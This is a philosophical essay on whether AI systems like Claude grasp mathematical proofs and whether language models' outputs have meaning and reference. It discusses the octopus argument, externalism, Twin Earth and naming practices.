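On the experience account, the kernel grasped nothing, and neither did Claude unless it has conscious experiences of the right kind. So a system may have proved a famous mathematical conjecture without grasping any of the proof. Human readers can grasp the proof as they work through it, but not all at once. At one line a second without a break, the original would take about 197 days to read and the shorter version about 21 hours. A supporter of the experience account can reply that nobody holds a long human proof in mind all at once either.

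On the norm account, the relevant evidence is how Claude responded to errors. When Lean rejects a faulty step, a system working with it has to find another. Rousse would ask whether the system changed the step because it was wrong or only because the input had changed. Lean's kernel applies a standard but isn't answerable for it, since people would expect its programmers to fix any bug. Mathematicians who accept the theorem because of the check do take on a commitment, which they can defend by citing the check even if they can't give the mathematical reasons. They have therefore responsibly judged the theorem to be true without grasping its proof.

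Two months before Alpöge released the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They accepted that AI can solve major problems (Terence Tao and colleagues, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", September 2026). Understanding in this sense takes more than grasping a single thought or checking every line, since a reader can verify each step of a proof and still not see why it works. The ability account explains this best, because a person who sees why a proof works can adapt its method to other problems. Mathematicians could gain this understanding by studying the shorter version or by asking Claude to explain it. The quality of Claude's explanations would also be evidence of how much of the proof it grasps.

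## Whether the words an AI produces mean and refer

A weather station's printout "Wind 20 knots" is right or wrong about the wind, though nobody thinks the station understands wind. So someone who denies that language models grasp thoughts still has to decide whether the models' sentences mean anything. Most people would say that "The morning star is Venus" means the same thing whether it comes from a language model or an almanac. Some philosophers deny this because the almanac has an author who meant the sentence, while the language model's sentence may have no such author.

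### The octopus as an argument

Readers often treat Bender and Koller's octopus, which learns English by tapping a telegraph cable, as an appeal to intuition. But their 2020 paper also contains an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms, such as strings of letters, and what speakers use them to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text receives only forms.
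3. Nothing can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller expected this limitation to show in behaviour. In their example, the octopus can't help when a bear attacks one of the castaways and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Language models now answer such questions sensibly. A defender of the argument can reply that good advice doesn't show that a system knows what a bear is, but the argument then depends entirely on step 3.

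Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, replies that statistics can uncover things that nobody recorded in the data. In early word vectors, the difference between "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", although the training text didn't label words by gender. So a model can learn something about meaning from form, but this doesn't settle whether it can learn which things the words stand for.

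The argument's conclusion is also about what the octopus knows. A child who passes on a telephone message in a language she doesn't speak still delivers a meaningful message. For a similar reason, Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the octopus is a poor test of whether words refer.

### An argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) base their argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* on two premises: that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions.

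To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Her statement would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. Speakers can also defer to one another's intentions. If Sita had only overheard someone say that a bat was stuck in the window and then reported it, "bat" in her report would mean whatever the first speaker intended.

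Many other words leave similar choices open. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention matters for every expression, not only ambiguous or incomplete ones, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, so the speaker's intention has to determine even which variety she is speaking. They don't require her to think about this consciously. In their sense, when Sita says "bat", she intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains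 why she says the word.

They give several reasons for thinking that language models have nothing like this. Tokens often don't match meaningful units. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for words. Training rewards predicting tokens, and the software picks each token partly at random, whereas Sita chooses among ways of expressing one belief. They also say "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

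This last claim is true only of the vector a model starts with, because the network then revises it to fit the surrounding words. If the revised vector leads the model to write about wings, it plays much the same role as Sita's concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a state may distinguish two uses of a word without being about anything in the world, which is the vector grounding problem. This reply is serious, but it makes their second premise depend on an unsettled question about internal states.

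Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from text they consider meaningless. They answer that readers pretend the text has meaning. If an ant crawling in the sand happened to trace the words "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by could read them although they meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers give such marks ersatz meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal that can. In their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in that answer. Readers assume it means the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative.

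This is hard to accept. The ant's trail is no evidence about bats, because bats had nothing to do with its shape, but the chatbot's answer is reliable because of what people have written about bats. Explaining that reliability would require mentioning the flying mammals but would not require mentioning cricket bats.

### Twin Earth and chains of use

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth associate exactly the same beliefs and images with "water". (Putnam ignores the fact that Oscar's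 own body contains water.) But Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. If someone brought Oscar a glass of XYZ and he called it water, he would be wrong. Since what is in their heads is the same, something outside their heads must make their words refer to different things.

Putnam also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which other people could tell the two apart.

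Kripke describes how people can rely on one another in this way when they use names. Each speaker takes a name over from earlier speakers. Koch imagines Martha, who has lived in isolation and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. This is false, and it is all she has heard about him, but when she asks who Obama is, she is asking about him. Kripke adds that the person who receives a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference". Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

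A comparison with Twin Earth weakens another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compared language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning although the copier intends nothing, and a model's text might similarly get its meaning from the training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy has meaning only if the copying preserves it. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and print the same sentences. They conclude that training isn't sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

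Such a language would be hard to devise, for the same reason that it is hard to reread every 8 in a language model's training text as sixteen. If someone did devise one, an externalist would say that one model's words have English meanings and the other's have English* meanings. Oscar and his double are also alike inside, and nobody concludes from this that their words are meaningless.

### Whether reference passes through training data

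Koch argues that the names a language model produces refer even if the model has no mental states. He leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything. On his account, Kripke's intention serves to keep a speaker's use of a name continuous with earlier uses. Once people have learned a name, they needn't keep renewing the intention, as long as they don't decide to use the name differently. But something must secure continuity when they first learn it, and in people this is plausibly an intention. In a language model, he says, training secures it, because developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts. He extends the argument to words such as "gold", which people could have introduced by pointing to samples.

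Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a similar argument, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate with an adapted example. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's inputs are likewise "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". This replies directly to step 2 of the octopus argument. They allow that reference may require an intention, but think it would be a very slight one, such as a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They see no clear argument either way on whether models can have such an intention.

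Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that such a general intention couldn't determine which of several things a word refers to. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a name refers to the main source of the information in the training data, then a system that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score may be referring to Muhammad Ali.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler gives an example that suggests an answer. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to the one whose details the computer is using, although nobody at the bank has either of them in mind. The customer called Muhammad likewise brings his own name into the exchange. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, adds that if nothing in the context settles who a name refers to, it is ambiguous, as people's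 words sometimes are. This seems right, and it means that some outputs lack a definite reference, but this doesn't make the rest meaningless.

Wheeler and Green reject Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green points out that one of those texts may record someone looking at a beach ball and calling it red, and a model without perception can't use the word that way. But Martha could refer to Obama without being able to recognise him, so a word can keep its reference even when it loses some of its uses.

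Wheeler objects that training treats texts only as data about sequences of words and so ignores what they mean, just as someone counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books would ignore what Kant meant. He relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which ChatGPT attributes to published documents and not to introspection. Training also preserves more than his comparison suggests. Nobody could work out Kant's views from a count of "and", but a language model can summarise them because what people wrote about Kant shaped its weights.

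Wheeler himself thinks that ChatGPT's sentences can be true because of what its designers intended. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", it displays a truth because its designers built it to do so. ChatGPT's designers likewise built it to give true answers. But the thermostat's designers also chose what its display would mean, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided what each sentence about Peano would mean. Intending answers to be true assumes that they already mean something. Designers' intentions may help explain why ChatGPT's output isn't an accident like the ant's trail, but they don't explain why "Peano" refers to Peano.

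Green offers a simpler argument that doesn't require a theory of names. J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and conforming to a certain grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb, but not knowing that it means that the dog barks. His words would still have their usual meaning, and could be true or false. If dust settled in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar had nothing to do with the arrangement. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. His argument covers "and", "not" and "every", which nobody could have introduced by pointing at something.

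But English and English* have the same grammar, so sensitivity to grammar can't determine which of them a model is using. The model must count as using English because it learned from speakers of English. Green's account therefore needs a historical link too, though a less specific one than Koch's.

### Using a name without sustaining it

Grindrod accepts that people may have needed intentions to establish the conventions of a language, but this doesn't show that everyone who later uses those conventions needs the same intentions. He draws on Evans's later work on names, which distinguishes producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers can interact with the thing named, recognise it and add new information about it, while consumers rely on the information that producers supply. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and can still use it to talk about Aristotle.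 Evans thought that consumers must intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod defends a version of the account without this requirement.

On this view, a model trained only on text is a consumer of every name it uses. It can use "Venus" to refer to Venus, but it can't sustain the practice of using the name. If everyone stopped observing the sky, models could keep producing sentences about Venus, but nobody would check them against the planet. Consumers can still change a practice. Grindrod imagines an influential historian who spreads a falsehood about Aristotle, and notes that a language model with enough influence could do the same.

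Grindrod also uses Millikan's account of language, on which words and grammatical forms survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. For example, people keep using declarative sentences partly because they give hearers true beliefs. A word has its meaning because of this history, whatever the speaker is thinking. The ant's trail has no such history. Grindrod also denies meaning to the output of a very simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one, because the program doesn't capture why people use the words. This seems too strict, since the words that such a program reproduces from English text are plausibly still English words. The program's shortcoming is that it doesn't tend to combine them into sensible sentences.

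### What each position affirms

Søgaard identifies five positions on whether language models have semantics:

1. They have only syntax, as Searle and Bender and Koller hold.
2. They have the part of meaning that consists in relations among words, but no reference. Piantadosi and Hill hold this view.
3. They also have reference, because their internal structure matches the structure of the world. Søgaard defended this view in earlier work.
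4. They have reference because of their place in a history of use, as Cappelen and Dever, Mandelkern and Linzen, and Koch argue.
5. They can get reference only from training on human feedback. Søgaard attributes this view to Coelho Mollo and Millière, though they also suggest that predicting text may be enough in some domains.

Søgaard now combines the third and fourth. He thinks internal structure is a natural explanation of how colour words refer, and history is a natural explanation of how names refer.

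He suspects that people who take the first position really mean the second, since models are so good at drawing inferences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are an exception, because they deny that even "and" means anything in a model's output. They point out that the rules for "and" also describe an electrical gate that is on only when both its inputs are on, and conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if it joins sentences that already have content. That may be correct, but it gives no independent reason to think the sentences lack content.

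Søgaard's list is about semantic understanding, whereas Koch's claim is only about words. In Søgaard's main objection to the fourth position, two models trained on the same text complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One has learned that people slam doors, and the other has only associated doors with Benny. Their histories are the same, so history can't explain why the first seems to understand the sentence better. This is a good objection to the claim that being part of a history of use is enough for understanding. But Koch can accept it, because both models may have produced a word that refers to doors.

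Søgaard rejects the fifth position because feedback training could leave a model unchanged. There would then be two identical models, only one of which had reference, which he finds absurd. Externalists already accept something similar, since Oscar and his double are internally identical but refer to different liquids.

### True sentences that nobody has asserted

On Frege's view, "The morning star is Venus" expresses the same true thought whoever or whatever produces it. Anyone who accepts that a model's output is an English sentence should therefore accept that it can be true, whatever is happening inside the model. But Frege's theory doesn't specify which marks belong to English. For that we need something like the externalists' account, on which a model's output belongs to English but the ant's trail doesn't.

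A computer's clock can supply a time when the thought also depends on when the sentence is spoken, as with "It is raining". If nothing in the circumstances settles who "she" refers to in a sentence, Frege could agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that the sentence doesn't express a complete thought, but he would have no reason to say the same about "The morning star is Venus".

Like an actor's lines, a model's sentence can express a thought that nobody has judged to be true or asserted. Judging also differs from asserting, since people judge many things silently and liars assert things they don't believe. Green draws a similar distinction in Austin's terms. Someone who utters a Swahili sentence knowing what it means performs a locutionary act. If they also commit themselves to its truth, they perform an illocutionary act, in this case an assertion. Green takes no position on whether language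 models can do either. He thinks critics confuse what a speaker means with what the words mean when they argue that a model's words are meaningless because it lacks communicative intent.

Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that even human speech often lacks the complex intentions that Grice described. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" probably doesn't intend her father to recognise her intention. Leighton also points out that people request and use much of what models write with intentions of their own. If someone asks a model to draft an email and then sends it, the sender has asserted its contents. But if someone asks a model which planet is the morning star and believes the answer, perhaps only the reader has judged it to be true, and nobody has asserted it.

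Whether a model asserts anything affects why a reader is entitled to believe its answer. Someone who asserts something vouches for it, and others can hold that person responsible if it is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that if models don't assert anything, their outputs aren't testimony, and we need another explanation of how people gain knowledge from them. Perhaps readers rely on a model's record of accuracy, as they do with a thermometer. That explanation works whether the model's sentences have real or ersatz meaning.

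### Images, tools and checks

Many AI systems now learn from images as well as text, so step 2 of the octopus argument doesn't apply to them. An image, like text, reaches the network only as numbers. But this doesn't by itself show that the system has no contact with coconuts, because light from a coconut reaches a human brain only as nerve signals.

In Evans's terms, a model with a search engine remains a consumer, because the search engine just gives it more text. A system that controlled a telescope could find Venus each night and report its brightness, which would make it more like a producer. It could also name a new comet by picking it out in the sky, whereas Koch says a text-only model could introduce a name only by giving a description. To keep acting as a producer, the system would have to recognise the comet on later nights, perhaps from stored records.

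A coding agent can already do something similar when it creates and names a file. The computer's file system connects the name to the file, and programmers who use the name are talking about that file. This does not seem to require the agent to have had a communicative intention.

Suppose a system with a camera classifies the cricket bat in the window as an animal, prints "A bat is stuck in the window" and calls a wildlife rescue service. It would be natural to call the sentence false, as it was when Sita said it. The same internal state explains why the system printed "bat" and why it called the rescue service. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could deny that this state is an intention, but it makes the system's word "bat" mean the animal, as Sita's intention did for hers.

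Being able to check a claim doesn't usually change what it means. "The calendar now works" means the same whether or not a coding agent has run any tests. But an agent that prints the sentence only after the tests pass, and withdraws it if one later fails, comes closer to judging that the sentence is true. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms, as this agent does, from being answerable for one's claims. If the calendar still shows the wrong dates, its users will probably blame the programmer who accepted the agent's work.
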